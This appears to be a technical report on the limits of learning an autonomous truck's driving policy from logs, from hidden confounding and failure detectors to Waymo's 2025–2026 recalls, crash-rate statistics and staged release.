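Braking cuts the risk of a collision from 10% to 2% when an ambulance is coming. If every truck braked on every approach, 0.2% of approaches would end in a collision, compared with 1% if none did. But the learner has only the totals in the last two rows, where braking appears to make a collision 16 times as likely, because drivers brake when danger is near. Statisticians call the siren a hidden confounder, an unrecorded variable that influences both the action and its outcome.

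An offline learner trained to avoid collisions would learn from this log not to brake. An uncertainty penalty wouldn't prevent this, because the log has 1,000 records of braking and the models in an ensemble trained on them would give the same wrong answer. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023) therefore estimates the uncertainty due to hidden confounding separately and accounts for it during training.

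Behaviour cloning fails too. If the camera shows no sign of the ambulance, the policy that copies the drivers most closely brakes on a random 10% of approaches. It would have 92 collisions in 10,000 approaches, compared with the drivers' 28.

More records of the same kind don't help, because the same totals could arise under very different effects of braking. To calculate the collision rate if trucks always braked, engineers need to know what would have happened if drivers had braked on the 9,000 approaches where they kept going. Without further assumptions, those approaches could have produced anywhere from 0 to 9,000 collisions, so the rate for always braking lies between 0.18% and 90.18%. For never braking, it lies between 0.1% and 10.1%. These ranges overlap, so engineers can't tell from the log which policy is safer. In *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*,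 Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022) prove that in some settings no method can reliably recover a policy's true value, even from an unlimited log. They offer algorithms that estimate a lower bound on that value.

Hidden confounding also undermines estimates that reweight recorded drives. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) shows that the bias can grow exponentially with the number of decisions if confounding affects every one. For example, if confounding makes each ratio of action probabilities 5% too high, the weight of a 100-step drive is too high by a factor of about 131.

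Other sensors can sometimes make up for a missing one. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an example in which a driver responds to car horns, and the positions of the surrounding cars determine when a horn sounds. A policy that can't hear the horns but has cameras on all sides can work out when to act and match the driver perfectly. Without side cameras, every policy is right only half the time. Kumor and colleagues derive an exact test for whether a policy can match the expert, but engineers can use it only if they have a diagram of which variables influence which others.

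A policy may also infer that the siren is on from recent events, such as other cars pulling over. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) uses the history of a drive in this way. But giving a policy more history can cause another problem.

### When more information makes driving worse

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can predict the driver's braking from the light and ignore the pedestrian ahead. It fits the log well, because the brake and the light go together. On the road, the light stays off until the policy brakes, and the policy doesn't brake until the light comes on. If engineers cover the dashboard, the network has to learn from the pedestrian.

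Recent history can mislead a policy in the same way as the dashboard light, because a driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and others in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* that compared a policy given the car's past positions with one that wasn't. The policy with the history predicted held-out driving better, but it covered about half the distance, needed human intervention more than twice as often (2.94 times compared with 1.30) and had more collisions (6.49 compared with 3.38). The collision counts varied widely between tests, but de Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in simpler games. When they printed the previous action on the screen in *Pong*, the policy's error on held-out data fell, but its game score also fell.

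Mallak and Maalouf's results may be another case of causal confusion, though they didn't test for it. Among their policies without a pretrained vision model, those that saw the last 16 images averaged at most 49% success in unfamiliar conditions, compared with 57% for the best single-image policy. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that the network combined the images poorly.

De Haan and colleagues train one network to work with any subset of its inputs, then use it to find the inputs that matter. They either run it to see which subset earns the most reward, or ask an expert what to do in the situations where different subsets lead to the most different actions. Both methods require the policy to act in the environment, so the haulage company would need live trials or a good simulator.

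*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) avoids this by targeting one known shortcut, repeating the previous action. The method works from the log alone, but only because the researchers knew in advance which information was misleading. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked to train the network to focus on relevant parts of the image, but the truck's log has no such records.

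A review in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) concludes that each form of causal confusion has so far needed its own fix, unless developers query an expert while the policy is operating, as DAgger does. None of the specific fixes has been shown to work on another form. ALVINN's reliance on a roadside ditch in 1990 looks like an early example of causal confusion.

### Logs that leave out failures

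People decide what goes into a log and when recording stops. Oh and Park, for example, trained their policy only on drives without accidents. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot data, finds that researchers often discard failed and nearly failed attempts.

Suppose an older controller approached queues of stopped vehicles 1,000 times with a safety driver in the cab. The driver took over 50 times, and 20 of those approaches would otherwise have ended in a collision. If recording stops at each takeover, the log contains 1,000 approaches and no collisions. Treating every takeover as a collision would instead overstate the risk by a factor of 2.5.

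A recording that stops early can also make a dangerous action look attractive. In fitted Q iteration, a record with no next state contributes only its immediate reward, so an action that provokes a takeover gets a higher Q-value if most later rewards are negative. Engineers can prevent this by labelling takeovers and continuing to record while the driver is in control, so that the log also shows how to recover. Stopped recordings did help pessimistic learners keep the simulated hopper upright, but that worked because the learners avoided everything outside the data.

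*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) measured how much a world model overestimates the success rates of surgical robot policies when the model is trained only on successes. The average bias was 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding failures to the training data reduced the bias to 0.140 but barely changed how well the model ranked the policies. *Rollout then Recycle* (2026) provides 3,118 policy runs on real robots for others to use, including 2,288 failures.

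Failed episodes can also be mislabeled as successes. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) found that in its two simulated tasks, 47.6% and 31.8% of the episodes labeled as successes had failed. Training on such labels rewards the learner for failed episodes.

### Can uncertainty estimates detect the change?

A policy that could recognise unfamiliar situations could slow down or ask for help before an accident. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran an early large-scale comparison of uncertainty estimates on data that differed from the training data. Methods that average several models, such as ensembles, did comparatively well. The tests used classifiers, which don't have to predict how a vehicle will respond to its brakes, so the results may not carry over to vehicle policies.

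Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested an ensemble of three world models on a problem much like the truck's. The models predicted how a T-shaped block would move when a simulated robot pushed it. When the researchers made the floor slippery, errors in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times their usual size, but disagreement between the models fell to 0.77 times its usual level. An alarm set to go off in 5% of ordinary runs went off in only 2% of slippery ones. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction.

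The models had learned to use the block's position but not its response to earlier pushes, so none of them detected the change in friction. Khan and Šiljak don't expect a more varied ensemble to fix this. Their ensemble was small and had far less training than the original model, but they found the same problem in that model.

Other studies also find that disagreement is least reliable in the situations where engineers most need it. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), the rank correlation between disagreement and prediction error was 0.678 near the training data but 0.027 for random behavior. *Biased Dreams* (2026) found that disagreement can become unrelated to error over long simulated runs. Both studies used models that predict compressed features of the sensor data, whereas Singh's much higher correlation of 0.90 came from a model that predicts a walking robot's measured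 state.

Measuring the difference between predictions and what happens works better. On the slippery floor, this difference rose to 2.08 times its usual size. The truck could compare the deceleration it expects with the deceleration it measures. With a friction coefficient of 0.1, the tyres can slow it by only about 1 m/s², so braking that should produce 2 m/s² would reveal the ice. The check works only after the truck has braked, and it would reveal almost nothing at a steady speed on a straight road.

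### Conformal prediction and failure detectors

Conformal prediction turns a risk score into an alarm with a known limit on its false alarm rate. Engineers collect 99 successful runs, record the highest score in each, and set the alarm just above the 95th lowest. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. That limit is no longer guaranteed if conditions change, such as when the road freezes. The method also does not guarantee how many failures the alarm will catch.

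*SAFE* (2025) detects failures by applying conformal prediction to a score calculated from the internal activity of a robot's policy network. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) adds runs with clutter, unfamiliar objects or reworded instructions to the data that train the detector and set its threshold. F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are right, rose from 0.41 to 0.54 on a real arm with a policy called π0. But always predicting failure would have scored 0.73, because more than half the runs failed. With a second policy, the improved detector scored 0.81, against 0.77 for always predicting failure. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the conformal guarantee under arbitrary changes.

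Test design can also make detectors look more accurate than they are. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared a detector called FIPER with a clock that received no sensor data. On a block-pushing task, the clock had a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of failures and successes it classified correctly) of 0.971, compared with 0.712 for FIPER. Successful runs stopped when the robot finished, while failed ones continued to the time limit, so elapsed time was enough to identify failures. In a separate experiment with 816 new runs, changing only the stopping rule raised the clock's accuracy from 0.500 to 0.965. When the score rewarded early alarms, the clock never significantly outperformed FIPER.

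Even an accurate detector may raise the alarm too late. The best monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) caught 99% of failures in one simulated test, with false alarms in 3% of successful runs, but its median alarm came 10 steps after the failure began. On a real robot at a stove, another monitor from the paper caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in 8 successful runs. These are too few runs to establish how reliable it is.

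Detectors for driving planners have done worse. In one set of tests in *Centaur* (2025), a detector at its most sensitive setting caught 47% of a planner's failures but classified only 35% of all scenes correctly. Raising the threshold increased accuracy to 71%, but the detector then caught only 7% of the failures.

### How many alarms are right

Suppose one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar scenes but also raises an alarm in 1% of familiar ones. In a million scenes, 100 are unfamiliar and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms among the other 999,900, so only about one alarm in 106 is correct. If a truck checks one scene per second, it gets a false alarm about every 100 seconds.

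For half the alarms to be correct, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.01%. Requiring two such detectors to agree would nearly achieve this if their errors were independent, and would still catch 90% of unfamiliar scenes. But low sun could easily cause false alarms in both detectors at once. Letting either detector raise the alarm would catch more unfamiliar scenes but nearly double the false alarms.

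*RESCUE* (2026) argues that the value of an alarm depends on how common failures are, the false-alarm rate measured in operation, and the consequences of acting or not acting. A thermometer could therefore make the truck's detector more useful by showing when ice is more likely. If 5% of scenes are icy on mornings below freezing, and the detector recognises ice as well as it recognises other unfamiliar scenes, about five alarms in six are correct. With detection rates like those of Khan and Šiljak's ensemble on the slippery floor, an alarm would instead lower the probability of ice from 5% to about 2%.

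## Rare hazards and the record of robotaxi fleets

Some hazards are so rare that even a very large log may contain no examples. Robotaxi fleets drive far enough to encounter them, and in the United States their operators must report safety defects to a federal regulator, which publishes the reports.

### How far a fleet must drive to record a hazard

Suppose a hazard occurs at random, on average once in 10 million miles. The probability that a log of n miles contains no example is then e^(−n/10,000,000). This is about 90% for a log of a million miles, and 99% for a one-year log from a truck that drives 100,000 miles a year. A company would need about 30 million miles of logs for a 95% chance of recording the hazard at least once, and about 157 million for a 95% chance of recording it at least ten times.

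The truck may never meet this hazard, but there could be many others like it. If there were 1,000 kinds of hazard, each occurring once in 10 million miles, the truck would meet one about every 10,000 miles. A million-mile log would contain about 95 of the 1,000 kinds. In later driving, the truck would meet a kind missing from the log about every 11,000 miles.

Engineers can estimate this last figure without knowing how many kinds exist. They divide the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the log by the number of miles driven. I. J. Good published this formula in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. In the example, about 90 kinds would appear once in a million miles, which again gives one new kind per 11,000 miles. The estimate holds only for further driving in the same conditions, so a log of dry roads gives no estimate for winter. Someone also has to decide which events count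 as the same kind.

### What a clean record can prove

If a fleet has a true accident rate of r per mile, it drives n miles without an accident with probability e^(−rn). This probability falls below 5% once rn exceeds about 3. After n miles with no accident, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n.

Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied this rule to fatal crashes in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads then saw about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

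A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of passing the test by driving 275 million miles without a death, and a fleet ten times safer would have a 74% chance. If one death occurs, the distance needed to pass rises to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles.

Comparing a fleet with human drivers on less serious accidents takes much less driving. If human drivers cause a certain type of minor crash once per million miles, 3 million miles without one are enough to show that a fleet causes them no more often. A fleet can therefore gather good evidence about scrapes and minor injuries long before it has any about deaths.

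### New software restarts the count

The bound of 3/n applies to the software that drove the n miles. Suppose a fleet has driven 100 million miles without a death, but its engineers released new software every 10 million miles. If every version was equally safe, the bound on the death rate is 3 per 100 million miles. If the versions may differ, only the last 10 million miles count towards the current version, and the bound rises to 30 per 100 million.

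Miles driven with an old version of the software may be poor evidence that a new version is safe, even if the two share most of their code. A recall by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, is an example. Waymo described the fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had features that stop them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After this change, some cars that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights drove on because the software determined that they were in the bus's way.

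The existing features caused this behavior only in combination with the new predictions, so the fault could not have appeared in any of the miles driven before August 20. The first known case occurred on September 22, about a week after Waymo installed the release widely. Waymo corrected the software in all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

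The correction was also a software change, and on November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the correction was complete, so it didn't end the problem. It may still have made incidents less frequent, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while nearly a year passed between the correction and the inquiry. If slightly more than half of the incidents came after the correction, the monthly rate would have fallen by roughly 80%.

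Retraining a learned policy can change its decisions in every situation, because they all depend on the same network parameters. Suppose the haulage company runs 100 trucks and retrains the policy every month on their latest driving. Each version drives about 830,000 miles before the next one replaces it. Even if a version has no accidents, the company could show only that its accident rate is below 3.6 per million miles, more than 300 times the human death rate.

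### Generated and oversampled hazards

Engineers can avoid some of this waiting by producing the hazards themselves, in simulation or on a test track. The rate of crashes due to a particular hazard is:

crashes per mile = hazards per mile × probability of a crash in each hazard

Testing by ordinary driving takes so long because the hazards are rare. Suppose a truck meets a queue of traffic hidden behind an icy bend once in 10 million miles. Engineers simulate 10,000 such queues, and the truck crashes in 200 of them, or 2%. This hazard then causes one crash per 500 million miles. Finding 200 such crashes on real roads would take 100 billion miles.

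Simulating queues doesn't measure how often real ones occur. If they are ten times more frequent than assumed, the crash rate is also ten times higher. The 2% is right only if the simulated tyres grip as real ones would. Engineers can also simulate only the hazards they think of, so adding up the crash rates for those hazards leaves out any others.

Traffic hazards suit this approach better, because engineers can measure how often drivers do dangerous things. *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trained simulated drivers to make dangerous moves at critical moments. It then reweighted the crashes, as in off-policy evaluation, to match how often such moves occur in normal traffic. If a car cuts in dangerously in one encounter in 100,000 on real roads but one in 100 in the test, a resulting crash counts as a thousandth of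 a crash. This method estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would. The estimate is right only if the test includes every move that could cause a crash in normal traffic.

Oversampling repeats the few recorded hazards in the training data so that they appear more often than they occurred. This keeps them from having too little influence on the network, but five recordings repeated a thousand times still show only five places. Oversampling can also make a policy brake too often. Suppose a dark shape on the road is a real obstacle one time in 1,000 and otherwise a shadow, and the camera can't distinguish them. If engineers repeat the obstacle records until they make up half of such cases, a policy that copies the drivers will brake for half the shadows it sees. Reducing the weight of the repeated records corrects this, but also removes much of the extra emphasis.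 Oversampling doesn't help the truck, because its log has no stops on ice to repeat.

### Waymo's five recalls

Waymo learns from more than logs. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, describes how the company runs closed-course trials and phased tests on public roads before it expands. The recall reports also mention maps, weather restrictions and remote assistance, which engineers design separately from any learned policy. Waymo's record therefore doesn't directly test log-only learning, but it shows which situations still cause trouble for a large fleet that has had live trials and engineered safeguards.

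The table lists Waymo's recalls between December 2025 and November 2026. The vehicle numbers count every car running the faulty software, whether or not it has shown the fault. The first three recalls come from the NHTSA filings, and the last two from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

| Recall | Vehicles | Behavior | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 (25E084) | 3,067 | Drove on while a school bus still had its lights flashing or stop arm out | Software, installed by November 17, 2025 |
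| May 2026 (26E026) | 3,791 | Slowed for a flooded lane but didn't stop | Interim limits on where and when cars drive |
| June 2026 (26E035) | 3,871 | Drove at speed into freeway construction zones | Software and operating changes, installed by June 29 |
| November 2026 (26E086) | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | None yet; cars stay off freeways |
| November 2026, manual traffic control | 4,488 | Failed to stay stopped for police hand signals | Software, installed by November 6 |

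The flood recall began with a single event on April 20, 2026, when an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The sensors had therefore worked, and the error was the decision to continue. An alarm for unfamiliar scenes might not have helped, because the software had already identified the danger.

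That same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. Its report, filed on May 6, describes this as an interim remedy, and NHTSA replied that Waymo still had to submit a description of the final one. A company can impose such a restriction within hours, and it reduces how often the cars meet a situation they handle badly, but it doesn't teach them how to respond to water. The haulage company could likewise keep its truck in the depot whenever the forecast is below freezing. The company would then depend on the forecast, and on the truck getting back before an unexpected frost.

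### Construction zones and closed lanes

Waymo reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that one car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operating changes to improve how its cars recognise and respond to closures.

On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and entered freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software may have wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The company restricted freeway driving again, and on June 8 its Safety Board decided to issue a recall.

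The first version of the report, which NHTSA received on June 17, described the remedy only in general terms, but the July 2 version is more specific. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. It also responds better to emergency vehicles in these zones. Waymo improved its identification of planned closures and made more remote assistance available to cars that enter one. It began installing the software on June 16 and started to resume freeway driving on June 25.

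Cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. Rivers, citing the new recall documents, reports eight such incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, three cars drove into a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame on November 5, and the next day a car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. These dates are uncertain, because KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on November 17, places both events in the previous week. That would fit the three incidents of November 9 better.

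The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways on November 11. It said that the cars' repeated entries into zones with workers and equipment posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" and had continued despite the corrective action after May 18. To return, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets, but continued testing on freeways with a specialist in the car.

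Waymo filed two recalls on November 19. The recall for closed freeway lanes still had no final remedy on November 30. The other followed a collision, reported in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A car was following a police officer's directions at an intersection when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A policy that acts only on current camera images would have no record of the instruction at that moment. Waymo has not said whether this happened.

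These events are rare. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week, so 11 incidents in 40 days is about one per 260,000 rides. The rate per freeway ride must be higher, since many rides never use a freeway. A haulage company with 100 trucks, each making one trip a day, would take about seven years to make 260,000 trips.

### What recurrence shows about coverage

The June report describes 13 cars entering construction zones, and there were 11 incidents in the autumn. These totals can't show whether the June software helped, because the June report gives no freeway mileage. If Waymo's cars drove four times as far on freeways in the autumn, a similar number of incidents would mean a much lower rate.

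In Phoenix the cars missed signs on a ramp, in the Bay Area they drove between cones, and on Interstate 280 a car tried to get around moving police vehicles. A human driver would recognise all three as temporary road closures. A neural network may represent them very differently, and training it on many recordings of ramp signs may not teach it about police vehicles. Engineers who count "construction zones" in a log can therefore find hundreds of examples and still have poor coverage. A fix based on the recorded examples could work well for those and fail on the next variation.

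This explanation could account for the recurrence, but so could others. The June software may have handled the same kinds of closure better but still imperfectly, or a later release may have introduced a new fault, as happened with the school buses.

Confirming that a fix works takes a lot of driving. Suppose cars entered closures once per million freeway miles before the update. Even if the update did nothing, there would be a 37% chance that they would drive the next million miles without entering one. Showing an improvement with 95% confidence would take at least 3 million miles without an entry. Waymo resumed freeway trips nine days after it began installing the update. It had restricted freeway driving until then, so its evidence that the fix worked must have come largely from simulation, test tracks or supervised driving.

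The events also came in clusters, with five cars on April 19, seven on May 18 and three on November 9. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, while human drivers miss signs for various reasons. The seven entries from May 18 may therefore amount to only one or two independent observations. The 3/n bound assumes independent events, so it would be too optimistic here. For training, too, seven recordings of one closure add little more coverage than one. A faulty fleet can also put workers at risk repeatedly in a single night, until someone intervenes.

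### Causes that remain undisclosed

The field for describing the cause is blank in the reports on floods, construction zones and school buses. Elsewhere, the school-bus report names the release, the changed component and the older feature it interacted with. The flood report describes what the car did, but not why the software continued after it detected the water. The June freeway report does not state how many of the seven Bay Area cars failed to recognise the construction zone and how many recognised it but prioritised something else.

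More recordings of cones might help if a network failed to recognise them, but might change nothing if it recognised them and the planner ranked another hazard higher, because the fault could then lie in a reward or a hand-written rule. An out-of-date map could also explain why cars missed the closures in Phoenix, where Waymo's first response included operating changes.

The reports also don't describe the training data, so readers can't tell whether Waymo's logs had few closures of these kinds or many that the training made poor use of. They omit the number of closures the cars handled correctly, so the 13 failures could be out of 100 closures or 100,000. Poor coverage is therefore a plausible but unproven cause of the freeway incidents.

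### Cruise and a safe stop that wasn't

Another operator's recall includes an official estimate of how rare a hazard can be. On October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then owned by General Motors. The robotaxi braked but struck her. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month.

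Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023. In its filing with NHTSA, it estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A million-mile log would have a 90 to 99% chance of containing no such event.

Pulling over is a sensible fallback after most minor collisions because it clears the road, but it was the wrong response with a person under the car. A haulage company that teaches its truck to leave the carriageway after an impact would face the same problem. Cruise's engineers could change the response once they knew about this kind of collision. They might have found the problem earlier by simulating collisions, but only if someone had thought to place a pedestrian under the car.

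### Crash comparisons with human drivers

Potter reports that, according to Waymo, its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. If these figures are roughly right, replacing human drivers with Waymo's cars on the same streets would prevent many injuries, even with the faults that led to the recalls.

An estimated percentage reduction in crashes is more precise when it is based on more crashes. Suppose human drivers would have had 20 serious crashes over the same distance and the robotaxis had one. That is a 95% reduction, but chance alone leaves a 95% confidence interval from 72% to 99.9%. If the robotaxis had 5 crashes instead of an expected 100, the reduction would be the same, but the interval would be narrower, from 88% to 98%.

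*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper by a Waymo team, covers driving without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. The robotaxis had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death per mile than human drivers. The robotaxi crashes come from reports that operators must send to NHTSA, and the human crashes come from police records for the same areas. The team adjusted the human data for where within each area the robotaxis drove. It also increased the human count of injury crashes because people don't report every crash to the police.

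One criticism is that the company chose the benchmark and its own staff did the analysis. Adjusting for unreported crashes also raises the human crash rate, although a modest error in that adjustment could not explain an 85% reduction. A more serious objection is that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking. That average is the right comparison for estimating how many injuries the fleet prevents in present traffic, but it is less suitable for judging whether the software drives as well as a sober person in a new car.

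Part of this objection doesn't apply to liability insurance claims, which don't depend on whether anyone called the police and mainly count crashes for which the insured driver was responsible. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024), by researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, compared these claims over 25.3 million miles of driverless operation. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury than human drivers in the same areas. Compared with human drivers in recent car models, the reductions were 86% and 90%. But Waymo took part in this study too, and the human drivers in recent models may include drunk drivers.

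Neither study covers enough miles to show that the death rate was below the human average. The larger one covers 56.7 million, about a fifth of RAND's 275 million, so even a record without any fatal crash would have been too short. Both studies also combine data from many software versions, so they measure the average safety of those versions, and the newest could be safer or less safe than that average.

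The peer-reviewed comparison excludes freeways, and its data end ten months before Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public, so it provides no evidence about the driving that the DMV stopped. Even a comparison that included freeways could miss the problem, because entering a construction zone without a collision doesn't count as a crash. Waymo reports no collisions in the 11 autumn incidents, but with so few incidents, the chance that an entry ends in a collision could still be as high as 24% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). That limit is higher if the incidents were not independent.

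Human drivers also enter closed lanes and pass stopped school buses, so a fair judgement would also need the rates at which they do so. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before it decided on the school-bus recall, but the recall report doesn't give the figures. A comparable rate for closed freeway lanes would show whether 11 incidents in 40 days is unusually many for the distance driven. A fix would be needed either way, because lane closures protect people working on foot a few metres from the traffic.

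## Safety cases, shadow mode and staged release

Before putting a new policy into full service, operators usually test it in stages that gradually give it more control or expose it to a wider range of real-world conditions. They then decide whether the evidence justifies a release. The table shows the usual sequence for a vehicle such as the truck.

| Stage | New evidence | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
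| Offline tests | Errors on held-out drives and gaps in the log | Effects of the policy's own actions |
| Simulation | How mistakes build up, and how the policy handles thousands of staged hazards | Whether real tyres, sensors and drivers behave like the simulated ones |
| Shadow mode | Unfamiliar scenes and disagreements with the driver | Effects of the policy's own actions on a real road |
| Closed course | Real braking, steering and delays with the policy in control | Ordinary traffic and unplanned events |
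| Supervised driving | How real traffic reacts to the policy | What would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over |
| Limited service | Whether the truck copes with nobody in the cab | Rare hazards, other routes and other seasons |
| Expansion | Rarer hazards and new places | Hazards too rare for the fleet to have met |

Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed one practitioner at each of nine companies in six countries for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026). The companies don't test in a fixed order, and may return to simulation when the software changes. Two practitioners want to move tests into simulation where possible, because physical tests are slow, expensive and potentially dangerous. But physical tests find faults that simulation misses. For example, one engineer warned that a neural network may behave differently once it has been converted to run on a vehicle's smaller computer.

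The haulage company's closed-course tests can start at low speed. On ice, the truck needs about 13 metres to stop from 5 metres per second, compared with 320 metres from 25 metres per second. Engineers can compare the low-speed stops with the simulator's predictions and raise the speed only if they match.

How often the safety driver takes over during supervised driving can be a poor measure of a policy's safety. California used to require companies to report every takeover. It dropped this requirement because, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the reports included routine and precautionary takeovers and provided little information about safety. Companies now report takeovers that follow a system failure, as well as hard braking and stranded driverless vehicles.

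### What shadow mode can reveal

In shadow mode, the new policy runs on the truck's computer and receives live sensor data, but a human driver or an older version of the software controls the truck. The computer records what the policy would have done. The company could run the policy this way for a whole winter before letting it drive.

The policy would then receive images of frost, low sun and snow-covered lane markings, which are missing from its log. Engineers could see how often its uncertainty alarm goes off and whether the computer runs the policy fast enough. The next training log would also include the drivers' braking on ice, which would show how the truck slows on a slippery road even without an emergency stop.

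Shadow mode also produces many disagreements. A policy that makes ten decisions a second makes 288,000 in an eight-hour shift. If the policy and the driver disagree on 1% of them, each truck produces 2,880 disagreements a day, and most may be harmless differences in style. Engineers have to pick out the ones that could matter, such as when the driver brakes for something and the policy doesn't.

Shadow mode is an open-loop test on live data. The policy's choices never affect the truck, so the test can't show their consequences. Suppose a driver on an icy road is travelling at 25 metres per second and starts braking 400 metres before a stationary queue. The truck stops after 320 metres. The policy, which learned on dry roads, would have started braking only 60 metres from the queue. That is early enough on dry asphalt, but on the ice the truck would have hit the queue at about 22.5 metres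 per second.

The shadow-mode recording contains no collision. It shows that the driver braked and the policy didn't, but the same disagreement occurs on dry roads whenever a cautious driver brakes early. Because the truck stopped 80 metres short of the queue, the recording doesn't show when the policy would have started to brake.

The driver also keeps the truck in its lane, so shadow mode can't show how the policy's small steering errors would build up.

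Engineers can partly fill this gap by recreating the moment of disagreement in a simulator and letting the policy drive from there. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) describe how their employer, Waymo, decides whether to release new software. One of Waymo's measures is a predicted collision rate, which combines actual collisions and near misses with those that occur only when engineers simulate a different course of events.

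### Matching the service to the data

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is designed and approved to run. The haulage company could base its ODD on the log and let the policy drive only on motorways between two depots, in daylight, on dry roads and above 5 °C. A person would drive in all other conditions. These limits would keep the policy closer to the situations it learned from, though they would not make it any better at driving on ice.

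California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to certify that their vehicles can't drive themselves outside the ODD. Companies must also list the conditions their vehicles can't handle reliably, such as snow, fog, black ice or construction zones, and describe what a vehicle does when it encounters one.

These limits work only if the truck can detect when it has reached them. After a clear night, a road surface can be frozen while the air above it is a few degrees warmer, so the truck's limit should be 5 °C rather than 0 °C. Black ice can also look like a wet road in camera images.

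Checks against the ODD miss any condition that nobody thought to list. Suppose a tanker has leaked diesel on a bend on a dry, sunny day at 15 °C. The truck passes every check, but its tyres have much less grip than on any drive in the log. The engineers listed temperature and rain because they associate them with poor grip, and diesel affects neither.

The standard ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise even when no component has failed. It divides scenarios into four groups by whether they are known or unknown, and safe or unsafe. A queue on a dry motorway is known and safe for the truck. Ice is known and unsafe, and the company can keep the policy away from it by excluding it from the ODD. The diesel spill is also unsafe, but it remains unknown until an engineer thinks of it or a truck drives into one.

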